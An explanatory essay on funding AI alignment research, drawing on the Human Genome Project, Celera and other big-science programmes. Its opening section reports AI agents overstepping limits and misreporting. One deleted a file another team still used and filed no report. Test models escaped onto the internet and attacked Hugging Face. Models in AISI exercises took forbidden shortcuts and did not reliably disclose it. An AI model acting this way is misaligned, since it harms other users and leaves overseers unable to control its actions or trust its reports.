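# What large genomics and neuroscience projects teach about funding AI alignment research

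## Central missions, distributed grants and alignment research

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and remain under human oversight, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), an announcement by the AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government. Governments, charities and AI companies all pay for this research, but people in the field disagree about how to organise it. Some want a large mission with one goal and a central plan, while others want many independent grants. Biologists have had much the same argument since the 1980s, first over the genome and then over the brain, and their funders have spent very large sums on both arrangements. People usually cite the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, as a success and Europe's Human Brain Project, which set out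 to simulate a brain on a supercomputer, as a warning.

### What alignment research is trying to fix

In late 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, published results for AI agents doing ordinary jobs. An agent is a model that carries out a task on a computer without a person directing each step. One job was to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several software teams. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that an agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This freed up space, so read narrowly, the agent did what it was told, but in a way that almost no one giving the instruction would have wanted.

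*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) traces behaviour of this kind to the way developers train models. Training reinforces whatever scores well on some measure, which is usually a stand-in for what people care about. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, for example, and passing a test stands in for working code. When a model can score well without doing what people want, it learns to pursue the score, which researchers call reward hacking. In one comic case, OpenAI built a scoring model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, but it happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning them excessively. In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out onto the internet during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat.

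How often models cheat depends heavily on the model and the task. AISI ran five leading models through hacking exercises that require finding a hidden piece of text within set limits. Over 475 runs each, the models took forbidden shortcuts in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). They also did not reliably report the cheating when AISI asked about it. The spread is wider on everyday jobs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%, and Faisal gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

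Those figures can support either side of the funding dispute. The nearly eightyfold gap between the best model and the worst suggests that some developers already know how to reduce the problem, so a large, well-run engineering effort might achieve a lot. Rogero is less hopeful, and finds no remedy that keeps working as models become more capable. One of the more successful remedies is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so that it does not learn to break instructions, but this has known gaps and researchers do not really understand why it works. A central mission makes sense if the field mainly needs more effort, but if it needs new ideas, a funder probably does better to back many people with different ones.

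Urgency makes a central mission more attractive. *Industrializing a small field*, an essay from August 2026, urges AI safety to turn quickly from a community into an industry, and cites the Manhattan Project as a good example. AISI's Alignment Project took the distributed approach, making 60 grants from a £27 million fund.

### Two ends of a range

In a central mission, one body sets a goal and a plan and steers the work towards them. In distributed funding, many researchers propose their own questions and compete for separate grants. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of fields from physics to sociology, treats the choice between them as a persistent problem of scientific strategy. The dispute was sharpest in the United States when the eminent physicists Philip Anderson and Steven Weinberg gave Congress conflicting testimony about the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator.

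The Manhattan Project is the standard example of a mission. Giudice (2011), in *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider*, lists its distinguishing features. Many scientists worked on a well-defined target that lay beyond existing science and technology. They had ample money (about $2 billion) and a fixed deadline. Theorists, experimenters, engineers and mathematicians had to work in mixed groups, and administrators from outside academia directly controlled the project.

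The classic case for the other end comes from Vannevar Bush, who had run American war research under President Roosevelt. In a report of July 1945, *Science: The Endless Frontier*, Bush argued that the government would help industry most by supporting basic research and training scientists, because new technology would follow from new science. The report also proposed what became the National Science Foundation in 1950. *Neutrino Physics in Historical Context* (2019) describes the proposal as a bargain: the state would go on paying at wartime levels, scientists would keep their autonomy, and the country would get economic growth and military applications in return. The bargain named no particular result and no date, so it is hard to say what would have counted as its failure. (Advocates of missions claim Bush too. The subtitle of *Industrializing a small field* is "Lessons from Vannevar".)

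### Goal, money and work

Most programmes fall somewhere between fully central and fully distributed, and placing them on a single scale leaves out a good deal. Setting the goal, allocating the money and doing the work can each be central or distributed, regardless of how the other two are organised.

The genome project had one agreed goal, but several funders paid for it, with no financial authority over the whole project, and 20 centres in six countries did the sequencing. The Alignment Project, by contrast, allocates money centrally but leaves the detailed goals and the work to separate teams. AISI pools money from a coalition of governments, charities and companies and runs one selection process, in which reviewers and a moderation board cut more than 800 applications to 101 and then to 60. Applicants choose their own questions within the broad aim of alignment.

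A funder can also pay for research without choosing which projects receive the money. OpenAI put about £5.6 million into the Alignment Project and states that its grant does not influence the selection process. This separation matters more in alignment research than in most sciences because OpenAI is a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most capable models, and the research may reveal faults in its products.

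Managers of large projects also use the terms top-down and bottom-up, which describe how a project makes decisions once it exists. *The Human Genome Project* (Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, 2003) gives the Manhattan Project as an example of top-down management and the Hubble Space Telescope as an example of bottom-up management, because teams of astronomers argue for different arrangements of Hubble's instruments and compete for observing time. Hubble was a single expensive machine and its funding was not distributed, yet the astronomers who use it still pursue their own questions. Collins and colleagues, who helped to lead the genome project, describe its decisions as deliberately bottom-up, with peer review (judgement by other experts in the field), advisory councils and workshops that drew on hundreds of scientists. This is the leaders' own account, and scientists at centres that lost their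 funding might have described the project differently. Still, it is evidence that a project with a fixed goal does not need top-down management.

The split also clarifies what scientists fear in a mission. *Neutrino Physics in Historical Context* lists three choices that scientists lost under big science: their research priorities, their instruments and their colleagues. The first concerns the goal, and the other two concern the work. A funder could centralise the money without taking away any of these choices.

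### Weinberg's worries about big science

Alvin Weinberg, the best-known critic of large programmes, himself directed a large laboratory, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had supplied enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project. (He is not the Steven Weinberg who testified about the Super Collider.) In 1961 he published the essay that gave "Big Science" its name, in which he asked whether it was ruining science and whether it was ruining the country financially.

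Weinberg worried that big projects depend on publicity because they need public support, and that as a result, in a line Giudice quotes, "the spectacular rather than the perceptive becomes the scientific standard". He also worried that they need administrators, who will favour the science they can understand, and that they make scientists think less carefully. Stefan Theil's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (Scientific American, 2015) quotes his complaint about "scientists' spending money instead of thought". Weinberg wanted to confine Big Science to the national laboratories and keep it out of the universities.

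Weinberg extrapolated the postwar growth in research costs and concluded that science would bankrupt the United States in about twenty years, which it did not. His other worries have held up better. Giudice, a CERN physicist writing in defence of large projects, concedes that the remark about publicity brings to mind some of CERN's own publicity for the Large Hadron Collider. Wolfgang Panofsky's account of the Super Collider supports the worry about administrators. Panofsky, for many years director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, blamed bureaucracy above all for the project's end. He said the Department of Energy managed it in such detail that staff avoided technically necessary changes to control costs, some decisions were made late or never, and the key scientists were left low in the chain of command.

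Problems with publicity and administration come mostly from putting a lot of public money in one place. Any rich laboratory can spend money instead of thinking, whatever kind of grant it has. Distributed funding also has a weakness missing from Weinberg's list. Theil notes that peer review tends to favour ideas that fit what the field already believes. This is a drawback for a young subject with no settled method, because reviewers may reject an unusual proposal that would have worked.

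### Five questions to ask of any programme

Comparing programmes as different as a gene-sequencing consortium and an AI safety grant fund requires common terms. Five questions cover most of what funders argue about.

1. Could anyone check whether the goal had been reached?
2. Was a method known at the start?
3. Who allocated the money, and who checked them?
4. Were the results shared?
5. What evidence of outcomes exists?

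A goal is checkable if an outsider could establish that the programme had missed it. One target of the genome project was to finish 95% of the gene-containing part of the sequence at 99.99% accuracy, which even a hostile laboratory could have tested. "Understand the brain" can't be tested this way. Alignment goals are only partly checkable. Anyone can count how often an agent cheats in 25 scenarios, but the cheating rate is a proxy for what people want, and Rogero argues that training exploits the gap between a proxy and the real goal.

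Projects differ in how much of their method exists at the start. Biologists could already sequence DNA in the 1980s, but far too slowly, so the genome project had to make a known process faster and cheaper. Theil makes a similar point about the Graphene Flagship, a European programme to commercialise a material that already existed, and contrasts it with brain simulation, which had to bridge vast gaps in basic knowledge. *Emergence* quotes a 2014 New York Times article that said no one knew the laws connecting assemblies of neurons to thought, and that the big brain projects were spending too little of their money on finding them.

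A project can have too much oversight or too little. Panofsky complained that officials checked the Super Collider too much. In the Human Brain Project they checked too little, and mediators found that board members' own projects had gained from the board's funding decisions. It is therefore more useful to know who could stop a bad decision, and whether that person understood the science, than how much checking there was.

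Sharing matters because most of the value of a large data set or a new method comes from people outside the programme. Alignment research is less able to succeed in secret than the Manhattan Project was, because a safety method that one frontier lab keeps to itself doesn't make its competitors' models safer.

### Why success is hard to measure

Nearly every large programme can report impressive numbers of papers, users and patents, but these are weak evidence of its value. A programme that pays a thousand scientists for ten years will produce many papers whatever its merits, because the same scientists would have written papers on other grants. A funder needs to know the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the money had been spent elsewhere or not at all. No one can directly observe what would have happened, which is called the counterfactual.

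Collins and colleagues published a table comparing each goal of the genome project with its result. The project mapped 3.7 million single-letter variants in human DNA against a target of 100,000, and finished the sequence more than two years ahead of schedule for less money than planned. The table is strong evidence that the project met its goals, but it doesn't show what biology would have looked like without the project. A company called Celera Genomics also set out to sequence the human genome in May 1998, which hints that the sequence may have been coming anyway, and that the public project mainly determined whether researchers would have to pay a subscription to read it. This evidence is hard to use, however, because public genome money had already helped to develop the capillary sequencing method that sped up the work. Without the public project, Celera might not have existed, or might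 have started later.

The counterfactual also includes what else the money could have bought. The genome project cost about $3 billion, which would have paid for a very large number of ordinary grants. Nobody can name the discoveries those grants might have produced, and nobody advocates for them.

Distributed funding at least lets a funder compare the proposals it supported with those it turned down, which a single mission with a single team does not. In the Alignment Project's first round, 101 proposals reached the shortlist and 60 were funded, leaving about 40 that the reviewers thought promising but did not fund. Following both groups for some years would give a rough idea of what the grants added. The comparison would be imperfect, since the reviewers presumably chose the better proposals and some of the rejected applicants will find money elsewhere.

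People also remember large projects selectively. During the Second World War the United States spent, by Giudice's figures, about $3 billion on radar and $2 billion on the atomic bomb, yet those who want a crash programme for AI safety rarely cite radar as a model. The Super Collider is rarely mentioned when people list the achievements of missions, though it too had a goal and a plan. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after almost $2 billion had been spent, and according to a reader's letter in Physics Today's *Notes on the new Big Science*, hundreds of people then left American particle physics for astronomy or hedge funds.

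Very public failures become famous too. The European Commission chose the Human Brain Project and the Graphene Flagship in the same competition, and gave each a budget of about €1 billion. By 2015 the brain project faced an open revolt, while the graphene project had avoided controversy, and critics of big science cite the brain project. Famous cases therefore over-represent triumphs and disasters and mostly leave out middling programmes, so they cannot be used to estimate the odds that a new megaproject will succeed. They can still show how a particular arrangement of goal, money and work produced a particular result, provided that someone recorded the decisions in enough detail to follow them.

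## The Human Genome Project: a measurable goal shared by several funders

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and produced the first nearly complete sequence of human DNA. DNA is a long double chain made of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. Sequencing means reading the order of these letters. Two matching letters, one on each chain, make a base pair, and the human genome has about three billion base pairs. In the mid-1980s, when scientists first discussed sequencing the whole genome, even the best-equipped laboratories could read only about 1,000 base pairs a day.

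### A proposal most biologists disliked

In May 1985 Robert Sinsheimer, chancellor of the University of California, Santa Cruz, brought together 12 experts to debate whether to sequence the human genome. According to Hood and Rowen (2013), in *The Human Genome Project: big science transforms biology and medicine*, the experts thought it was technically possible but very hard, and split six to six on whether it was worth doing. Hood and Rowen estimate that perhaps 80% of biologists opposed the project over the next few years.

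The US Department of Energy was the first agency to fund the project, though it seemed an unlikely funder of biology. *Managing "Big Science"* (Lambright, 2002), a management history of the project, describes how Charles DeLisi, who ran the department's health research, moved $5.3 million into genome work in September 1986. The department had long studied radiation damage to DNA, and its national laboratories needed new work as demand for nuclear research fell. One academic called the effort "a scheme for unemployed bomb makers". In April 1987 the department's advisers recommended a programme that would start at $40 million a year and reach $200 million within five years.

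The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, at first did not want a major genome initiative. The Scientist's *NIH to Fund Genome Grants* reported in 1987 that the agency's advisers had agreed to keep giving peer-reviewed grants to individual investigators instead. The two agencies that later ran the project together therefore began by disagreeing about whether to fund a central mission or distribute the money among separate researchers.

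Opposition lasted until the launch. In 1990 Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, wrote to researchers across the country calling the project "a waste of national resources", and that July he and the Harvard microbiologist Bernard Davis testified against it in the Senate. Patrinos, DeLisi and Galas, in *Notes from a Revolution* (2017), call the objections "seriously misguided", and Hood and Rowen think virtually all of them proved wrong. These judgments come from people with a stake in the matter, since Patrinos, DeLisi and Galas each directed biological research at the Department of Energy and Hood co-invented the first automated sequencing machine. Some of the objections look stronger than these judgments suggest when considered one at a time.

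David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, estimated that sequencing the genome would take 100 years. Patrinos and colleagues accept that this would have been about right if technology had not improved. The planners postponed large-scale sequencing until better machines were available, which was largely what critics who wanted to wait had asked for.

Robert Weinberg, a cancer researcher at MIT, argued that the data would reveal little because so little of the genome codes for proteins. This was mostly wrong. Later studies comparing the DNA of sick and healthy people found that most variants linked to disease lie outside the coding regions. Hood and Rowen concede, though, that many of these links are hard to interpret and that an unknown fraction are noise.

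The most heated objection was that the project would take money from individual grants. Its planned budget of $200 million a year was about 3% of federal spending on biological research, and NIH's total budget rose substantially in the 1990s, so the project did not obviously reduce other grants. Here too, though, it is unknown what would have happened without the project. Davis argued that no organised project was necessary because individual researchers would sequence the genome anyway. Perhaps they would have eventually, but at great expense, since each laboratory looking for a gene had to search the genome afresh.

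Two other fears were partly right. Some critics expected the work to be too dull to attract good scientists. Collins and colleagues say the scale of the problem attracted excellent scientists, but Lambright reports that PhD students found sequencing tedious and that the large centres came to rely on technicians. Other critics feared that biology would become more political. By the end of the 1990s, the American president and the British prime minister had both been involved in disputes over genome data, and Lambright describes the project as "now politicized".

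### The plan of 1988

A committee of 15 scientists turned the proposal into something most biologists could accept. Its members included James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, and David Botstein, who two years earlier had warned against the "mindless big science of sequencing genomes". Their report, the National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion in all. American agencies were then spending about $30 million a year on the early stages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Effort to Map Every Human Gene Sought*.

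The committee estimated that the early years would require roughly $120 million a year for 1,200 people, $55 million for buildings and equipment, and $25 million for shared facilities, quality control and an advisory board. It attached conditions that answered the critics: the money had to be new, peer reviewers had to judge every award, and priority would go to proposals that might improve the scale or efficiency of the work five- to tenfold.

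The committee also advised against building one or a few large sequencing centres at that stage. It wanted small laboratories alongside medium-sized centres of perhaps 30 to 100 people, with several centres pursuing the same goals. Small laboratories had produced nearly all the important new methods in biology, and competition would show which groups deserved more money later. Under this plan, groups would compete for grants to pursue a central goal. The committee expected the arrangement to change as the technology matured.

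The work would start with maps. A genetic map shows the order of landmarks along the chromosomes, which researchers work out by tracking which landmarks family members inherit together. A physical map locates landmarks on the DNA itself. Both would help scientists find disease genes long before anyone had the full sequence, so the project could be useful even if sequencing stayed slow.

Scientists would also sequence smaller genomes first. By the committee's estimates, yeast had 0.5% as much DNA as a human, a roundworm 2% and a fruit fly 3%. Sequencing these genomes was practice, but it also had scientific value because biologists can find the counterpart of a human gene in a worm or a fly and study what it does there. Watson backed a joint effort on the worm by Robert Waterston in St. Louis and John Sulston in Cambridge, England, and their laboratories became mainstays of the human project.

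Most of the committee wanted a single lead agency, but Congress funded both NIH and the Department of Energy, which agreed in 1988 to collaborate. Watson took charge of the NIH part that year. The project officially began on 1 October 1990 and was due to finish in 2005.

### Three sets of targets

*Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the first joint plan of the National Institutes of Health and the U.S. Department of Energy, set modest five-year targets for sequencing human DNA. Scientists were to sequence 10 million base pairs, about 0.3% of the genome, and cut the cost to $0.50 per base pair. Most of the other goals concerned maps, smaller genomes, software and technology.

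Mapping went faster than expected, so the agencies replaced the plan two years early. In *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1993), Collins and Galas called for a capacity of 50 million base pairs a year by 1998. Sequencing the human genome at that rate would have taken 60 years, and they warned that finishing by 2005 would require $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone. The project also received less money than planned, $170.6 million in 1993 instead of $218.9 million. According to Lambright's figures, the American budget first passed $200 million in 1995, when the inflation-adjusted plan called for about $260 million.

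In 1996 NIH began pilot projects at six American centres to test whether large-scale human sequencing was feasible. The pilots were to cost $60 million over three years and cover about 3% of human DNA in the first two years. NIH would expand the work only if they succeeded, according to BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996).

The last plan, in October 1998, moved the completion date up to 2003. By then the project had finished only about 6% of the human sequence, after eight years and roughly $1.9 billion of American spending since 1988. A funder who looked only at that percentage might well have cancelled it. The finished maps, the falling cost per base pair and the sequences of yeast and bacteria were better indicators, and all suggested that the remaining work would go much faster.

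These are the main entries in the table of targets and results that Collins and colleagues published in 2003. (A centimorgan is a unit of genetic distance, usually about one million base pairs.)

| Area | Target | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | A marker every 2 to 5 centimorgans (600 to 1,500 markers) | A marker every centimorgan (3,000 markers) | September 1994 |
| Physical map | 30,000 landmarks | 52,000 landmarks | October 1998 |
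| Sequencing capacity and cost | 500 million base pairs a year at no more than $0.25 each | More than 1,400 million a year at under $0.09 each | November 2002 |
| Human variation | 100,000 mapped single-letter variants | 3.7 million | February 2003 |
| Human sequence | 95% of the gene-containing part, at 99.99% accuracy | About 98% of that part, at 99.99% accuracy | April 2003 |
| Smaller genomes | A gut bacterium, yeast, a roundworm and a fruit fly | All four, plus drafts of others including mouse and rat | April 2003 |

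Few research programmes can show anything as good. Even so, the leaders chose the yardsticks, and the table flatters them a little. Several of the targets date only from 1998, when the planners already knew a good deal about what they could achieve. The wording of the main goal also became narrower. *Five-Year Research Goals of the U.S. Human Genome Project*, which lists the 1998 targets, promises the "complete human genome sequence" by the end of 2003, whereas the table counts 95% of the gene-containing part as success. (The figure for what the project achieved varies too. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals* has 99% where Collins and colleagues have 98%.)

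At least one early target is missing from the table. The 1990 plan aimed to support 600 trainees a year, but three years later Collins and Galas called that target "unattainable" because too few places could train people across several disciplines.

### From 1,000 bases a day to 1,000 a second

At 1,000 base pairs a day, reading the human genome's three billion base pairs once would take about 8,200 years. By January 2000 the project's 20 centres were together reading 1,000 base pairs a second, day and night. At that speed, one pass takes about 35 days.

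The increase is 86,400-fold, but it compares one laboratory with twenty. Twenty laboratories at the old speed would have needed about 410 years, so the average centre had become about 4,300 times faster. Part of this gain came from hiring more people. Waterston's laboratory in St. Louis had 200 staff working in shifts that covered 19 hours a day.

One pass is also not enough. Machines read short fragments from random places, so some stretches are read several times and others not at all. If the fragments fall evenly at random, the unread share of the genome after *c* passes is about e<sup>−c</sup>, or 37% after one pass, under 1% after five and about 0.03% after eight. At the speed of January 2000, eight passes would take about nine months, which is still practical.

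Cost mattered as much as speed. Sequencing three billion base pairs costs $1.5 billion at $0.50 each, $750 million at $0.25 and $270 million at $0.09. Much of the money went to the years of development that made the low prices possible, which these sums leave out.

DNA sequencing improved through many changes to the existing method, which sorted fragments of DNA by size in a gel. Many scientists had hoped at the start that an entirely new method would replace it, but Hood and Rowen describe two alternatives that researchers tried and could not scale up. The improvements to the old method included better enzymes and dyes, automatic sample preparation, and machines that ran DNA through 96 thin tubes at once. Even these machines worked badly for their first few months in 1999, just as the centres were trying to speed up.

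Sequencing suited a jointly funded project. Everyone agreed on the unit of output, so the agencies could fund a dozen groups with different ideas and compare their costs and error rates. Improvements in one step, such as preparing the DNA, also helped everyone using the same process.

### Who was in charge

The project had no central financial authority, but NIH was its largest funder. Lambright's yearly figures add up to about $2.4 billion from NIH and about $950 million from the Department of Energy between 1988 and 2002. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, contributed $306 million between 1992 and 2000. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the project cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, less than the $3 billion Congress had expected. Sequencing human DNA accounted for only a small part of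 that cost.

NIH led the project informally. Lambright writes that it had only nominal control over its own university centres and none over its partners' centres. The partners were useful partly because they had different strengths. The Department of Energy knew how to manage large technical projects, and the Wellcome Trust could commit money quickly without waiting for a legislature. In May 1998, within three days of Celera's challenge, the Trust announced that it would double its support for Sulston's centre.

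The 20 centres, in China, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States, divided the genome between them and put their results into public databases. In one quality check, two other centres examined randomly chosen files from each centre. NIH staff received weekly reports on how much finished sequence each centre had deposited and could reassign a region if a centre fell behind, though they never had to. Eight scientists took responsibility for the quality of whole chromosomes and examined about 27,000 joins between neighbouring pieces of DNA.

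NIH also stopped funding centres that could not keep up. Collins and colleagues say that the centres that survived were those that kept improving, and that meeting the agreed goals was not enough. From 1998 most of the work went to five large centres, which together produced about 85% of the sequence. NIH funded three of them, the Department of Energy funded one and the Wellcome Trust funded one. Their directors' weekly telephone calls were "somewhat prickly" at first, because they had been competing for money months earlier, but they spent part of each call on a technical advance that one centre could teach the others.

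The agencies let many groups compete and then gave more money to the best, as the 1988 report had envisaged. The timing seems to have been important. If the agencies had concentrated the money in 1990, they would have been choosing groups before anyone knew which methods worked. Production would have slowed if the money had still been spread out in 1999.

The project's leaders cite a meeting in Houston in February 1999 as their best example of bottom-up decision-making. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson at NIH, proposed bringing forward a rough draft of the genome by 18 months, to spring 2000. The centres had finished less than 15% of the sequence and would have to raise output about tenfold in a few months. Earlier attempts to more than double or triple output in a year had nearly always failed. The directors raised objections but then agreed, and they delivered the draft by 26 June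 2000.

Lambright describes the same period as much more top-down. He calls it a "crash program" that went against NIH's culture, with Collins as "field marshal" taking reluctant directors "to the woodshed". Sydney Brenner, who had sat on the 1988 committee, complained that the project had become "a bit like Stalinist Russia". These accounts are compatible if directors helped to choose the strategy and then had much less freedom in carrying it out. Even at its most centralised, the project differed from the Manhattan Project because Collins couldn't give orders to the Wellcome Trust or the Department of Energy. In 1999 the department came close to making its own agreement with Celera. Because the genome project succeeded with so little central control, it is hard to cite as proof that such control works.

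### Ethics, planning and the leaders' own lessons

Watson announced at the start that 3% of the NIH genome budget would go to studying the ethical, legal and social effects of the research, and later raised the share to 5%. The Department of Energy set aside 3 to 5% of its own genome budget. No large scientific project had done this before. Based on Lambright's figures, 5% of NIH's genome spending would have been about $120 million by 2002.

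The programme paid for work on privacy, genetic testing and discrimination, and workshops that taught genetics to more than 3,000 judges. Its leaders' main evidence of influence is that more than 40 American states passed laws against genetic discrimination, many using model wording that grew out of the research. These laws are better evidence than a count of papers, although some states might have passed them anyway.

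Green, Watson and Collins, in *Twenty-five years of big biology* (2015), draw six lessons from the project:

1. Embrace partnerships.
2. Share data as widely as possible.
3. Plan for data analysis.
4. Give priority to developing technology.
5. Address the effects on society.
6. Be audacious yet flexible.

They use "flexibility" to mean revising plans at regular intervals, as the project did in 1993 and 1998, while keeping explicit milestones and measures of quality. All three men had directed the NIH genome programme, and they leave out competition. Lambright, an outsider, lists competition among the centres and with Celera as one of the five main reasons for the project's success. Patrinos and colleagues also think that Celera sped up the public effort.

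The third lesson comes from a mistake. The centres sequenced the genome in segments of roughly 100,000 to 300,000 base pairs, and thousands of these then had to be joined by computer into continuous chromosomes. Green and colleagues admit that the need for this step, which proved technically hard, became apparent only late in the project. They credit the "heroic efforts" of a small group of specialists with solving the problem in a matter of months.

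The planners had some warning in 1988, when the National Research Council asked whether repeated sequences would complicate the assembly of a single continuous genome and recommended pilot projects to find out. It also wanted research on data analysis and suggested about $5 million a year for a central sequence database. Yet ten years later, evidently no one had the job of answering the council's question about assembly. The milestones may have contributed, since they measured sequence production in detail and a centre could meet them without knowing how to assemble the whole genome.

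### What "finished" left out

On 14 April 2003 the agencies announced that the human sequence was finished. By their definition, a finished sequence had fewer than one error in 10,000 letters and gaps only where existing technology could not read the sequence reliably. That standard still allows up to 300,000 errors across three billion letters. The draft of June 2000 had about 150,000 gaps, and the finished version had fewer than 400.

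The gaps were few, but some were very large. They included the dense DNA around the centres of chromosomes, where thousands of nearly identical stretches follow one another. Short fragments from such a region all look alike, so a computer can't tell where each one belongs. Hood and Rowen estimated in 2013 that at least 5% of the genome was still unsequenced or unassembled. The 2003 claim of 99% was therefore accurate only for the part of the genome that contains most of the genes.

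The National Human Genome Research Institute said it expected the missing regions to contain very few genes, and that closing the gaps would take new technology and individual research projects rather than more industrial-scale sequencing. It was sensible to end the project there, since another few years of the same work would have added very little.

Closing the gaps took almost two decades and required new technology. In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published a gapless sequence of 3.055 billion base pairs. Its members used machines that read much longer fragments of DNA, often long enough to span the repeats. They also chose cells with two nearly identical sets of chromosomes, so they did not have to separate the versions inherited from each parent. The new sequence added nearly 200 million base pairs and 99 probable protein-coding genes. The cells had no Y chromosome, and researchers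 completed that sequence in 2023.

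## Celera, open data and what the genome sequence returned

Celera set out in May 1998 to sequence the human genome within three years, at a much lower cost than the public project. Its leader, Craig Venter, came from The Institute for Genomic Research, a non-profit laboratory that held one of NIH's pilot sequencing grants. He had argued for years that the public effort was too fragmented. Perkin-Elmer, a manufacturer of sequencing machines, backed the venture. According to *The Celera paper* (2001), a news report in Genome Biology, Celera ran 300 of the newest machines like a factory and produced 175,000 fragments of sequence a day.

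Celera planned to publish some data every three months, sell subscriptions to its database and patent a limited number of promising genes. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) cites reports that drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, while universities and research institutes paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. The subscribers knew that the public project would release the same genes free within about two years, but Venter explained that "they didn't want to wait for it".

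### One large jigsaw or thousands of small ones

Sequencing machines read only short fragments, so a computer has to join the fragments whose ends share the same letters. *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, a review of genome assembly, compares this to solving a jigsaw puzzle.

The public project assembled the genome in small sections. Its scientists cut the genome into large pieces, copied each piece in bacteria (the copies are called clones) and worked out where each clone belonged on a map. They then shredded the clones and read the fragments. Celera skipped the mapping and shredded the whole genome at once, a method known as whole-genome shotgun sequencing. This was quicker to start but made the fragments much harder to put back together. Celera's paper, *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), reports 27.3 million fragments, averaging about 540 base pairs each. A clone of 150,000 base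 pairs, read equally thoroughly, would give about 1,400 fragments. Repeated sequences also cause less trouble when each clone is assembled separately, because a repeat is confusing only if two copies fall within the same clone.

The leaders of the public project had considered the shotgun method and rejected it, mainly because they feared gaps and errors. Venter had more reason for optimism than they acknowledged. The method had worked on a bacterium in 1995 and on the fruit fly by 2000.

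Celera still relied heavily on public data. Its own fragments covered the genome 5.11 times over. The formula for random fragments given earlier implies that this would leave about 0.6% of the genome unread, or some 17 million base pairs. Celera then downloaded the public sequence, cut it into pieces of 550 base pairs and combined them with its own fragments. This raised the coverage to about eight times, which would cut the unread part to roughly one million base pairs. Real fragments are spread less evenly than the formula assumes, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much the public data helped.

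The Sanger Institute's *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain* puts the public share higher, at about 60%. The public sequence that Celera cut up had 7.5-fold coverage, which brought the combined total to 12.6-fold. The Sanger Institute was Sulston's centre and so not a neutral source, but Celera's paper also states that both of its assemblies used public data. The 2001 genome therefore could not show whether the shotgun method would have worked on human DNA without the public project. The public project could not use Celera's data in return, because users had to agree not to redistribute it.

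### The race to a draft

Celera's announcement put the public project's federal funding in some danger, though the project kept it. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data sharing (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), describes open calls to end the funding. In May 1998, Venter suggested to the project's leaders that they leave the human genome to Celera and sequence the mouse. In June, a House committee asked whether the private effort made the federal one redundant. Francis Collins replied that nothing bound Celera to its promise to release data, and that its shareholders might change their minds. Maynard Olson, a leading genome mapper, warned that the shotgun method would leave gaps that hampered later research.

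Until then the aim had been a nearly perfect sequence. The new plan was to produce a working draft first, with lower coverage and more gaps, and finish it afterwards. A draft would put most of the genome in the public domain as soon as possible. It also made scientific sense, because evidence was growing that even a rough sequence was extremely useful for finding disease genes.

The centre directors agreed in Houston in February 1999 to bring the draft forward by 18 months. This required a tenfold increase in output, but they were less reluctant than that suggests. Collins and colleagues recall that Sulston, Waterston and Eric Lander of the Whitehead Institute had wanted a dramatic acceleration since the mid-1990s, though they disagreed sharply about how to achieve it. By 1999 the necessary automation, software and machines existed.

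President Clinton announced the draft on 26 June 2000 with both teams present. The public project had negotiated a tie with Celera that included this date, but it was not ready. David Haussler of the University of California, Santa Cruz, told Tech Brew (*The Human Genome Project’s legacy is still yielding new advances*) that about a month beforehand the project had only a "pile of DNA" fragments. Jim Kent, a graduate student there, wrote 20,000 lines of code in four weeks to assemble them. Both teams published their drafts in February 2001. *Looking back at the first twenty years of genomics* (Quackenbush, 2022) calls the result a "co-victory", brokered in the hope of ending an increasingly bitter quarrel in the press.

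### How much of the speed came from competition

The timing suggests that Celera made a large difference. Within nine months of Celera's announcement, the Wellcome Trust promised more money, the agencies set an earlier deadline and the directors agreed to speed up the draft. Hood and Rowen also credit Venter's plan with persuading government funders to back a draft.

Even if Celera deserves all the credit for the speedup, it saved about 18 months on the draft and two years on the finished sequence. Some of that saving would probably have come anyway. Before Celera existed, Sulston and Waterston had argued that ordinary improvements in existing methods would be enough to finish before 2005. Celera and the public project also used the same new sequencing machines.

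The most likely explanation is that Celera forced a decision that the directors had been unable to agree on. They could carry it out because the project had spent eight years building maps, methods and sequencing centres. If a rival had appeared in 1990, no one could have increased output tenfold in response. The race was also not a clean test of private competition against public planning, because Celera used what the public project had produced. The episode therefore doesn't show that a funder could have skipped the planning and invited companies to compete.

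### The Bermuda Principles

Celera could use the public data because of a data-release rule the project had adopted two years before the company existed. Until 1996, American grant holders had up to six months to release their maps and sequences. In February of that year, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda at the Wellcome Trust's invitation. Sulston and Waterston proposed releasing human sequence every day, as they already did with roundworm sequence.

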